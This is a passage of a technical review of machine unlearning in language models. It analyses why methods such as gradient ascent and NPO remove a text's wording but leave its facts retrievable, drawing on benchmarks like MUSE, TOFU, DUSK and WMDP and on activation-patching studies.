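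$$\text{KnowMem}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\,a\big)$$

$Q$ is a set of question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the forget texts. ROUGE here means ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) gives more recent figures, including some for SimNPO. Its NPO scores are close to those Lee and colleagues obtained with a retain term. In the table, "Retain" is the question score on material the model should keep.

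| Model | News: wording | News: questions | News: retain | Books: wording | Books: questions | Books: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 0 | 0 | 48.3 |

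On the news articles, NPO again removed nearly all of the wording and little of the content, much as the first view predicts. Gradient difference brought the question score down to the retrained model's level, but most of that forgetting was probably general damage, since the score fell by 50% on forget questions and by 48% on retain questions. Under NPO, the score fell more on retain questions (31%) than on forget questions (10%). The retain questions may have suffered because the retain term is also a loss on texts. It keeps the retain articles likely as running prose but, on this view, need not preserve the answers to questions about them.

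The results on the Harry Potter books fit the view less well. After SimNPO training on the text of the novels, the model scored zero on questions about them but kept 72% of its score on articles from a fan wiki. The model may have scored zero partly because some of the questions ask for the books' wording. One example in MUSE asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the correct answer is a line of dialogue from the book.

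Answers in the news set can also come straight from the articles. One question asks which position a politician has taken up, and the answer, "The SNP's new treasurer", repeats the article's phrase. NPO training had lowered the probability of such phrases inside the articles, yet the model still gave most of the answers in response to questions. The loss lowers the probability of words in a particular context.

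Lowering the question score has been difficult with other methods too. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, reduced it without a large loss on MUSE's retain questions, but the model then did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Some of the damage therefore did not show up in MUSE's retain score.

### How models recite a text

The evidence suggests that recitation and factual recall are only partly separate in the network. The first view would be strongest if they used entirely separate parts, because training could then disable one without affecting the other.

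*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports that memorized paragraphs produce larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs do. It also identifies an attention head in a low layer that attends mainly to rare words. Changing a few distinctive words early in a prompt often corrupted the whole continuation. Recitation therefore seems to rely on cues in the original wording, and a question about the content may not contain those cues.

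In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained two copies of a Pythia model from the same checkpoint and inserted new passages into the training data of only one. They then replaced internal states computed from the prompt with states from unrelated text. Some memorized tokens changed, but others did not depend on those states and followed from ordinary grammar. Even the copy that had never seen the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens. Huang and colleagues infer that a model memorizes some of a passage and reconstructs the rest with its general language ability, and that many different prompts can produce the fairly abstract internal state that triggers this.

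They tested what this means for unlearning by applying gradient ascent to passages that a small model had memorized, each split into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. After unlearning, the model's output from the original prompt still matched 19 tokens on average. The match rose to 31 tokens when one word of the prompt was replaced with a similar word, and to 35 when the prompt began or ended at a different point. The figures for altered prompts overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording, because they give the best result from about a thousand variants of each prompt, and some variants included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. They still show that unlearning can depend on the wording of the prompt even when, as with the poem, the only goal is to suppress an exact string.

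Later work is consistent with this. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, searched a model of the same size for the smallest sets of internal connections that account for recitation, and found that 5% of the connections or fewer were enough in each case. Connections that start a memorized passage could also continue it, but those that only continue it could not start it. An unlearning method could therefore stop a recitation by blocking its start while leaving the connections that only continue it intact.

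Recitation also involves a large part of the attention mechanism. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL, choosing heads that contributed little to predicting Wikipedia text. Given 32-token openings, the model then recited 473 passages, down from 5,540, and it predicted Wikipedia text slightly better. When they used a different benchmark to choose the heads, they switched off a different set, and recitation again fell sharply. They measured language modelling, not answers to factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model kept its facts.

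*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) compares recitation and factual recall more directly. It sorts directions of weight change by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights move that way. Removing low-curvature directions strongly suppressed recitation. It also disproportionately harmed the model's ability to answer factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved its ability to answer questions whose prompt contained the needed information. Recitation and factual recall thus seem to share some weights. They also differ, however. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a whole paragraph, unlike a single fact, cannot be stored as one encoding at one point in the model.

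### The same facts in several styles

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, each time in a different style, such as an interview or a numbered list. The other sixty are divided among the documents, twelve to each. Unlearning one document should remove its wording and the facts about its own twelve professors, but keep the shared facts, because the other documents still contain them.

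After gradient ascent, the model's continuations overlapped less with the forgotten document than the retrained model's did, scoring 22 against 35 out of 100. On questions about the twelve professors, the unlearned model scored 24.3, down from 83.8 but well above the retrained model's 5.2. NPO with a retain term gave similar scores, 30 for wording and 27.1 for questions. Without the retain term, NPO left both scores above the retrained model's.

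According to the paper's appendix, the forgotten document describes each of its twelve professors in all five styles. If so, the facts partly survived even though the forget set contained five versions of each. But all five are biographical prose, and the test uses questions. Jeung and colleagues also stopped every method once the score on facts found only in the retain set dropped below 70, so longer training might have removed more but also lowered that score further.

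Their results also count against a strict reading of the first view. Gradient ascent lowered the score on the forget-only facts by 71% and on the retain-only facts by 41%. General damage should affect both about equally, so training on the prose must have specifically weakened answers to questions about the professors it described. The score on the shared facts fell by 49%, slightly more than on the retain-only facts, although the forget set contained just one of the five versions of each shared fact. Under NPO with a retain term, that difference nearly disappears, with falls of 45% on the shared facts and 42% on the retain-only facts.

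### When losing the wording is enough

Whether a surviving fact counts as a failure depends on why someone wants the text removed. Copyright protects the expression of facts, not the facts. A newspaper may object when a model reproduces its report of an earthquake, but not when the model states the magnitude or the date. By this standard, NPO's result on MUSE's news articles would count as a success if the model had not also become worse at answering questions about other articles. Lee and colleagues apply a stricter standard, assuming that the owner of a text wants both the wording and the knowledge removed. Jeung and colleagues fall in between because they want the model to lose only the facts that no remaining document supports.

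Privacy requests usually concern the fact. Anna Weber gains little if a model withholds her number after one sentence and gives it after another.

For hazardous knowledge, the wording hardly matters, because a paraphrased laboratory protocol is as dangerous as the original. Batorski and colleagues built this difference into GROM, a method that calculates a change to the weights without gradient training. For MUSE and TOFU, it lowers the scores of tokens from the forget texts. For WMDP, it disrupts an internal representation instead because, they argue, lowering those scores has little effect when the answer is a multiple-choice letter.

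Their comparison suggests that this reasoning underestimates NPO, at least when the damage elsewhere is large. NPO cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 73% to 27%, close to guessing, and accuracy on MMLU from 65% to 51%. Gradient difference also reached 27% on the biology questions, but its MMLU score dropped to 26%, so that model had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject.

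### Why the loss does not force a narrow change

The imaginary filter proves that the loss permits a change confined to the trained wording. It does not prove that training will find one. Gradient ascent has no filter to attach and has to change weights that the network already uses for many prompts. With a small learning rate $\eta$, one step on the text $s$ changes the log-probability of another text $s'$ by approximately

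$$\Delta\log p_\theta(s')\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(s')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(s)$$

The dot product measures how much the two texts depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero, the step does not change the log-probability of $s'$. If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, $s'$ loses half as much log-probability as $s$. Two sentences about King's birth both depend on the lookup at "King", so we would expect some carry-over from one to the other. The same applies to NPO, whose first step is the same as that of gradient ascent. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the overlap can change as training proceeds. A retain term can also oppose the part of the change that affects other texts, including changes to weights that the two sentences share with the retain set.

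Experiments do find carry-over. For example, Ye and colleagues found that training on prose affected fill-in-the-blank items. The narrow result may also be partly due to timing, since Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that memorized wording fades before deeper forgetting begins.

Ordinary training poses a harder problem for this view. Its loss also contains only the probabilities of particular texts, yet models trained on prose can answer questions about its content. In DUSK, the score on questions about the forgotten document's professors was 83.8 with training on the document's prose and 5.2 without it. If a loss on texts can teach facts that a model can then use to answer questions, unlearning's use of such a loss cannot by itself explain why its effects are narrower.

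A defender of the view can reply that raising a text's probability is a different task from lowering it. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is high only if every token is likely. A model that confidently predicts all of "Stephen King was born in 1947" must therefore predict the year. But one unlikely token is enough to make the product small, and that token need not be the year. If training makes "was" unlikely after "Stephen King", the sentence becomes improbable, but "1947" can remain the most likely answer when the model is asked when he was born.

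## Second view: the updates fall on the wrong tokens

A loss on whole texts doesn't specify which tokens to suppress, and the second view holds that training often suppresses the wrong ones. Most of the change goes into template tokens, which make up the stock phrasing of an answer, while keyword tokens such as a name or date keep too much of their probability. The model can no longer produce the trained sentence, but it still gives the fact when a prompt bypasses the blocked phrasing.

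### The push on a single token

In the gradient ascent loss, every token of a forget text adds its own log-probability and therefore its own gradient. With $p_i$ for the probability of the $i$-th token given the tokens before it, Wang and colleagues write the gradient for one text as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{p_i}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_i$$

They call $1/p_i$ the inverse confidence and blame it for excessive unlearning. This term grows as a token becomes less likely, so training gives the most weight to the tokens it has already suppressed.

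The factor $1/p_i$ has no upper limit, but $\nabla_\theta\, p_i$ shrinks along with $p_i$. The net effect is easiest to see at the logits, the scores $z$ that the network turns into probabilities. If $y$ is the token in the forget text and $v$ is any token in the vocabulary, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p_v$$

The first term is 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for all others. In a vocabulary of two tokens, where $y$ has probability $p$, the gradient is $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$ and its length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. The length is about 0.014 when $p$ is 0.99, 0.71 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1.40 when $p$ is 0.01.

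Ordinary training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so its updates shrink as it raises a token's probability. Gradient ascent lowers the probability, so its updates grow and then level off. A token at 99% probability hardly moves at first, while one already down to 1% gets an update about a hundred times as strong.

Wang and colleagues tracked the consequences on TOFU over about 60 training steps. At each step, they compared the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain sets to measure how much the step harmed the model's performance on each. Under gradient ascent, the harm on the retain set closely tracked the harm on the forget set, and both were greatest between steps 20 and 40.

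NPO's fading weight $W$ is the same for every token in a text, so it can weaken the push but not redistribute it among tokens. Suppose the first word of an answer falls to a hundredth of its original probability while the year's probability doesn't change. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Wang and colleagues used for NPO on TOFU, $W$ drops from 1 to 0.18. The push on the year then drops by 82%, even though the year is as likely as before. NPO can therefore nearly stop because a template token has become less likely, without having lowered the keyword's probability.

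Wang and colleagues propose two objectives that reduce the updates separately for each token. Token-wise NPO weights each token by its probability before and after training, so the year in this example would keep a weight of 1. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by $p_i^{\alpha}$, which is close to zero for any token that training has already made unlikely.

### Why shared phrasing can dominate

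In a model that has learned a set of answers, template words such as "The full name of the author is" are usually more predictable than the name that follows, so the gradient formula gives each of them a smaller update than the name. If the template still loses more probability than the name, the likely reason is repetition, since the same phrasing occurs in many answers and each name in only a few.

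In an invented example, a forget set has 100 answers, each with one template token at probability 0.99 and one name token at 0.9. The template tokens all depend on the same weights in the same way, while each name depends on weights that no other token uses. A training step lowers a token's log-probability in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. For a template token, 100 identical gradients contribute to that product, giving $100\times 2\times 0.01^2=0.02$. For a name, only its own gradient contributes, giving $2\times 0.1^2=0.02$ as well.

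With a step size of 1, both kinds of token therefore lose 0.02 in the first step, although the push on each template token is only a tenth as strong. The template tokens are then at 0.970 and the names at 0.882, so $1-p$ has tripled for the template tokens but has risen by less than a fifth for the names. In the second step, a template token loses 0.175 and a name only 0.028. The template tokens fall faster because they are repeated and because the push grows as the probability drops.

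Real gradients never separate this neatly. A retain set with the same phrasing would also push the probability of the template tokens back up. TOFU's retain set has this phrasing, because its answers about the authors to be kept begin in the same way.

### Templates and names in TOFU

To see which tokens lose probability in practice, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used the TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. One answer opens with "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeats the place and date of birth from the question, and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The name is the keyword, and nearly everything before it repeats the question or a stock phrase. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights and tracked

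$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

where each $L$ is the average of $-\log p$ over tokens of that kind. A ratio of 1 means that both kinds are equally suppressed, and a higher ratio means that the template has lost more. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning.

A rising ratio does not show that the model can still give the name, because the names may have become too unlikely to appear even if the template's probability has fallen more. Yoon and colleagues therefore asked the question, supplied the template (the answer's opening up to the word "is") and let the model continue. It gave the correct name in about 90% of cases throughout unlearning, even at stages where it seldom or never gave the name from the question alone.

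This result distinguishes the second view from the first. The supplied opening is the trained wording, so the name survived in the context where training was supposed to make it unlikely. A loss that applies only to particular texts could explain why a fact survives in other texts, but not why the keyword survives in this one. However, the sample is small, with only ten authors in the forget set.

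Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in varied ways before unlearning. One question, "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City…", became a remark about someone born there who became a known author, followed by a request for the name. They discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. With the varied questions, the loss ratio under gradient ascent settled near 1. The model gave 30% of the names after 25 steps and none at later checkpoints, and supplying the template no longer helped.

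Only the questions changed and the answers kept their stock phrases, so repetition in the answers cannot be the whole reason the template lost more in the first experiment. Yoon and colleagues attribute the imbalance to rigid questions and rigid answers reinforcing each other. In the example above, the push on "The full name" depends on the internal state at that position, which depends on the question. When the questions differ, the pushes on the same phrase probably overlap less and have a smaller combined effect.

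The varied questions also reduced the damage elsewhere. On the retain set, the average of three utility scores was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions. On questions about real authors it was 0.49, compared with 0.40, and on general facts the two were almost equal, at 0.61. Some of the benefit may come simply from shorter training, because the model lost the names in fewer steps. But the low retain score after unlearning with the original questions is also what one would expect if training had suppressed phrasing that the other authors' answers share. (The same template also mattered for relearning: fine-tuning on similarly phrased questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back.)

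Whether keywords keep too much probability after unlearning depends on the method and the size of the forget set. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability of the tokens that carry the core of each TOFU answer, for three sizes of forget set, and compared it with that in a retrained model. The retrained model gave these tokens about 0.4, presumably because it can guess many word endings and common answers. NPO left them between 0.53 and 0.57, above the retrained level at all three sizes. Gradient ascent with a retain term left them at 0.58 with 20 authors to forget, but pushed them below the retrained level with ten authors (0.31) and two (0.34). The second view therefore describes NPO better than gradient ascent in these runs.

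### Confident or uncertain tokens?

If training focuses on the wrong tokens, an obvious remedy is to weight each token by its importance. Researchers disagree about how to identify important tokens, and two methods use almost opposite rules.

Koh and colleagues give more weight to tokens at positions where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many candidates. Entropy is low after "the author", where few continuations are plausible, and high just before a first name, which could be almost anything. Each token's weight is proportional to the entropy at its position, and the weights average 1 within an answer.

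The method in Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, on the grounds that these are the ones it has yet to forget. The weight on a token with probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=\beta\,\frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

The weight rises from 0 for a token with probability 0 to $\beta$ for a token with probability 1. Unlike NPO, the method needs no frozen copy of the original model, because the weight depends only on the probability the current model gives the token.

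However, the push is the weight multiplied by $1-p$, and $1-p$ is small for exactly the tokens that CALIBURN favours. The table shows this product for a two-token vocabulary, without the rescaling for answer length that both methods apply.

| Probability of the token | Gradient ascent | Weighted gradient ascent ($\alpha=5$) | CALIBURN ($\beta=2$) | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.0008 |
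| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.022 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

CALIBURN and entropy weighting are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Of the three probabilities in the table, both push hardest at 0.5, and both push a suppressed token far less than gradient ascent does. CALIBURN pushes about 35 times as hard as entropy weighting on a token the model is almost sure of, but on a token at 1%, entropy weighting pushes more than 250 times as hard as CALIBURN, though still lightly. With a real vocabulary, entropy weighting can reduce the push on unlikely tokens even less, because the remaining probability may spread over thousands of other tokens, which keeps the entropy and therefore the weight high.

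Uncertainty identifies keywords better than the correct token's probability does. Koh and colleagues used human-readable labels of the important words in TOFU to measure how often each rule gives a randomly chosen keyword token a higher weight than a randomly chosen template token. Guessing would score 0.5. Entropy beat every other rule by at least 0.06, and the best rule based on the correct token's probability alone scored 0.66. Weighted gradient ascent and token-wise NPO did no better than guessing.

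*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) used a different set of labels and reported scores of roughly 0.67 for entropy and 0.33 for weights that rise with confidence. Weights that rise with confidence thus tend to favour template tokens. The paper's own method scored 0.75. It assumes that a token belongs to the template if suppressing it also makes the model worse on the retain set. During unlearning, a small scorer learns from each token's internal state which tokens the model can suppress with little harm to performance on the retain set.

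Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, identify keywords by how much they depend on the question. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides the nouns in the question and records how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. Hiding "Stephen King" and "year" should change the probability of "1947" a lot and that of "in" very little. The importance score weights this change at 70% and entropy at 30%. The stricter version of the method applies the unlearning loss only to the 20% of tokens with the highest scores.

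Wu and Zhou also give a theoretical argument for selection. They treat the part of the gradient that removes the targeted knowledge as signal and the rest as noise. If only $K$ of an answer's $T$ tokens contribute signal, selecting those tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio roughly in proportion to $T/K$. For a 30-token answer with six keywords, the improvement would be about fivefold. But the argument assumes that template tokens contribute only noise, and noise here means harm to other knowledge. So it gives a reason to expect selection to do less damage to that knowledge, but no reason to expect forgetting to extend to new wordings.

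### Does choosing keywords help with new wordings?

On TOFU, token selection improves both forgetting and retention. Wu and Zhou report the usual measure, extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs to see less of a text to complete the rest. On a Llama 2 model, applying NPO only to the selected tokens cut the score on the forget set from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised the score on the retain set from 0.47 to 0.66. Both scores are computed on the original wording, so they provide little evidence of whether the forgetting extends to other wordings.

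Wang and colleagues also calculated extraction strength on rephrased texts. For a Llama 2 model that had to forget ten authors, the score on rephrased forget texts fell from 0.41 to 0.080 with NPO, to 0.010 with token-wise NPO and to 0.005 with weighted gradient ascent. The two token-wise methods also kept far more of the rephrased retain texts, scoring 0.35 and 0.40 compared with 0.13 for NPO. Koh and colleagues found that the rules these two methods use were no better than guessing at picking out keywords, so their advantage must come from something else, most likely from stopping the updates on each token separately.

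Yüce and colleagues tested the choice of tokens and the brake separately. They combined different token weights with plain gradient ascent and with a saturating loss, $p^{\beta}\log p$ for each token. This loss reaches its minimum at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, so minimizing it does not push a token's probability below that level. To measure forgetting, they asked about each fact in several paraphrases, had a language model judge the answers and used the worst case as the score. The table gives the percentage by which this score fell on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

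| Choice of tokens | Plain gradient ascent | Saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | not reported | 50 |
| Correct keyword labels | 47 | 90 |
| Learned scores | 31 | 62 |

With the correct labels and plain gradient ascent, forgetting was no better than with the brake alone. Adding the brake to the correct labels nearly doubled forgetting. A version of the learned method that also adjusts the brake to each token's score reached 84. Performance on the retain set fell by 8% or 9% with the brake alone and by 4% with the brake and the correct labels. In this experiment, choosing keywords improved forgetting across paraphrases only when training could also stop lowering the probability of a token that was already unlikely. Each figure comes from a single run.

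Moving from prose to questions is a larger change of form. Yang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the text of the Harry Potter novels and tested it with 500 questions about them. NPO with a retain term lowered the question score only from 40 to 34, while CALIBURN lowered it to zero. Under both methods, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 60% to about 59%. MMLU would not reveal damage to answers about other novels, so these results do not prove that the model lost only its knowledge of Harry Potter.

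They also trained variants of the method on a small set of 132 questions and answers. The full method reduced the score to 0.7. Applying the same weighting to whole answers, as NPO does, instead of to separate tokens left the score at 35. Treating tokens separately but comparing them with the frozen original model gave 21. These results support the view that a whole-text loss directs much of its update at the wrong tokens. But they don't show that CALIBURN succeeds by finding keywords, since on TOFU a preference for confident tokens favours the template. The pattern may differ in fiction, because in one example from the novels the probability of words such as "magical" dropped more than under NPO.

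The benefits are harder to judge on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, where the answer is a letter. Wu and Zhou found that selecting tokens for NPO lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised MMLU from 54.8% to 56.9%. At nearly equal MMLU scores, Koh and colleagues found an accuracy of 36.5% with entropy weighting and 37.3% with NPO. Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap, 28% for CALIBURN and 63% for NPO, both without a retain term. But NPO had barely lowered the original model's accuracy of 64%, which suggests that the gap reflects a weak setting for NPO more than a general advantage of that size. Yüce and colleagues warn that older methods often look poor because researchers tune them less carefully.

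### Text without templates

TOFU fits the second view unusually well because its 4,000 answers follow a few patterns, often repeat the question and typically end with the one detail that matters. News articles and scientific papers have no such template, yet the MUSE results show that facts from them also survive unlearning in other forms. Common words and constructions recur in any text, but they also recur in the retain set, so the retain term protects them.

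Selecting tokens also seems to help less when the material is less artificial. On TOFU, with a Llama model of eight billion weights, Yüce and colleagues measured 67% forgetting with weighted gradient ascent and 95% with their learned token scores. For ten real people from RWKU, in a different model, the figures were 78% and 81%, and the loss on the retain set fell only slightly, from 26% to 23%.

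Real facts can still come with repeated phrasing, especially when the training data are questions. In their work on the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues included questions that copy the form of the forget questions but ask about something else, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The model answered 36% of these correctly before unlearning. After training on the narrower question set, it answered 26% correctly under NPO and 6% under gradient difference. Accuracy on general knowledge fell less, from 86% to 85% under NPO and 64% under gradient difference. Part of the training's effect was evidently tied to the form of the question. Part was evidently also tied to the topic, because accuracy on questions about the space shuttle Challenger unrelated to the disaster fell from 44% to 16% under NPO and to zero under gradient difference.

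A deeper problem is that suppressing the right token in one context may not suppress it in another. Putting all the weight on "1947" adds no new contexts to the loss, so the imaginary filter from the first view could satisfy a keyword-only loss by blocking the year only after the openings used in training.

Yüce and colleagues found something like this with an earlier method that applies its loss only to nouns. In the original wording, it produced almost as much forgetting as their own method, with extraction strength scores of 0.047 and 0.035 respectively. That success did not carry over to paraphrases, where its forgetting score was 41% and theirs was 84%. The noun-based method also uses a different kind of loss, so the choice of tokens may not be the only cause.

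Yoon and colleagues got their best result without token weights, by varying the questions that led to the same answers. This variation both reduces the overlap among the template gradients and makes the name unlikely in more contexts, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. A direct test would apply a keyword-only loss to uniform questions in one run and to varied questions in another, then ask for the name in wordings that neither set contains.

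## Third view: the fact stays stored and only its retrieval changes

The third view traces form dependence to the way a network stores and retrieves facts. Its argument has four steps:

1. Feed-forward layers store a fact in their value vectors, the fixed directions that a layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Many prompts can activate the same value vectors, and they do so by partly different retrieval routes.
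3. Unlearning changes the routes that the forget texts use and leaves the value vectors as they were.
4. Prompts that use other routes therefore still produce the fact.

In the earlier invented example, King's name added 3 points to the score of "1947". Suppose those points come from a single value vector that adds 1.5 points per unit of its coefficient. The coefficient is 2 after "Stephen King was born in" and 1.8 after a question about his age. Training could shrink the value vector to a tenth of its length, which would leave 0.3 points for the sentence and 0.27 for the question. It could instead lower the coefficient to 0.2 only after the sentence, which would again leave 0.3 points for the sentence but 2.7 for the question. Or it could leave the 3 points in place and make another part of the network subtract 2.7 whenever the sentence appears.

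This view covers both the lowered coefficient and the subtraction, which suppress the fact without erasing it. But suppression alone doesn't explain form dependence, because a model could suppress a fact equally however the prompt is worded. The suppression also has to depend on the wording, and most of the experiments below don't test whether it does.

### Restoring parts of the original model

This view began with an experiment by Hong and colleagues, in the same study that found the output matrix almost unchanged. They unlearned ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, from each of two seven-billion-weight models, Llama 2 and OLMo. They used gradient difference and DPO, with forget texts taken from OLMo's own pretraining data and from a public replica of Llama's.

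They then asked the unlearned models about the concepts and put back one kind of component from the original model, in five neighbouring layers at a time. To measure the effect, they compared the scores $z$ that each model gave to all possible next tokens:

$$\text{KRS}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\,z_{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\,z_{\text{original}})}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, averaged over ten questions per concept and the next 30 tokens of each answer. If restoring a component reduces the difference from 10 to 2, the knowledge recovery score (KRS) is 0.8. A score of 1 means the model again behaves exactly like the original.

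Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer of both models. Restoring the attention outputs in the middle or late layers gave scores above 0.3, and restoring the coefficients of the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs and coefficients together gave a peak score above 0.9.

Attention seems to have mattered mainly through its effect on the coefficients. When Hong and colleagues restored attention but held the coefficients at their unlearned values, the score reached only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo. Restoring the late coefficients without restoring attention still brought the score to 0.8. They conclude that training changed how the models retrieve their knowledge but left the knowledge in place.

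The near-zero score for value vectors is only limited evidence that training left them intact, because restoring a value vector does little while its coefficient stays low. The score would also have been low if training had damaged both. The high score for coefficients is more informative. Restoring the coefficients worked with the unlearned model's value vectors in place, so those vectors must still have been working.

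The score is limited because it measures closeness to the original model across the whole vocabulary and does not count correct answers. The reported scores also do not separate gradient difference from DPO, which is not likelihood-based.

### Does the restored part bring the answer with it?

The main objection to the experiment is that restoring the original model's coefficients and attention outputs may give the unlearned model an answer it no longer has. The original model produces these values anew for each question, and it has largely computed its answer by the last layers. A feed-forward layer in Llama 2 has 11,008 coefficients at every token position, more than enough to identify "Hermione".

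Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, showed that such a transfer works even in a model that cannot have kept the facts. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on all of TOFU and another without the authors to be forgotten. While the second model processed a question about one of those authors, they replaced its state at the last position, in one layer, with the state from the first model. The share of answer tokens it predicted correctly rose from 61% to 100%. (It started as high as 61% because it saw the earlier part of each answer and could guess many of the words that followed.)

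A retrained model thus gives the forgotten answers once it receives the right internal state, so recovering answers this way from an unlearned model does not show that it still stores the fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) avoids this problem by copying states in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, kept the original direction and added controls. They used Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, and three published versions that other researchers had made to unlearn hazardous biology. They tested these on the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP. For each question, they ran the original and an unlearned version, replaced the unlearned model's entire residual stream after a chosen layer with the original's, and let the remaining layers finish, a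 method they call activation stitching.

Only one of the three versions came from a likelihood-based method, SimNPO. That version's accuracy on the questions was 46.0%, compared with 65.0% for the original and 25% for guessing. Stitching at layer 14 raised it to 65.4%.

For the main control, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same question with the four options reordered, so that the correct answer had a different letter. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 64.0% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own version only 11.0% of the time, so the recovered answers had come from the original model. When they replaced the states at only the last position or the last five, accuracy was 47.5% and 52.1%, so the unlearned model's own processing of the rest of the question contributed little.

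A further test limits how much the original model can contribute. Sharma and Trivedi averaged the difference between the two models' states into a single vector and added it to the SimNPO model at layer 14 for 891 questions not used to compute it. Accuracy rose from 44.7% to 59.8%, compared with 44.9% for a random vector of the same length. One fixed vector cannot contain the answers to hundreds of held-out questions, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the SimNPO model. Some of the gain may reflect a general repair, since accuracy on MMLU also rose, from 48.9% to 54.9%.

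Sharma and Trivedi also restored original weights. Restoring one layer raised SimNPO's accuracy to 55% at best, and restoring four neighbouring layers raised it to 62%. Restoring eight consecutive layers, starting anywhere from layer 6 to layer 11, raised it to between 62% and 64%, and all of these runs include layers 11 to 13. Restored weights can bring back the stored fact itself, though not an answer computed for the current question. Layers 11 to 13 could therefore hold the missing facts, or they could hold a damaged step in retrieving facts stored elsewhere.

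The stitching results suggest another explanation for the high scores of late coefficients. In the SimNPO model, the layers after the fourteenth gave the right answers when they received the original model's state, so those layers do not block the answers for every input. A layer computes its coefficients from its input, so the late coefficients in Llama and OLMo may have changed only because earlier layers were sending something different. In that case, restoring the late coefficients corrected an effect of the earlier change and not its source.

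The other two versions were made with RMU and ELM, which are not likelihood-based. RMU trains a few layers to push the model's internal states on hazardous text towards a random direction, and ELM also edits only a few layers. Stitching restored both versions to nearly the original model's accuracy, and the control with reordered options again showed that the answers had come from the original model.

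However, Sharma and Trivedi report a test of RMU and ELM that does not use the original model. They took the unlearned model's average state on the biology questions, subtracted its average state on MMLU questions, and removed the resulting direction from its states at one layer. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM, without harming the MMLU score. Some of the knowledge had evidently stayed in both models. Sharma and Trivedi report no such result for SimNPO. RMU may also be unusually easy to undo this way, because it works by pushing states in a particular direction.

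### Value vectors that hardly move

Comparing the weights directly avoids the donor problem. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for value vectors that each stand for one recognisable concept. They multiplied the vectors by the output matrix to see which tokens each one favours. A vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 favours "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand".

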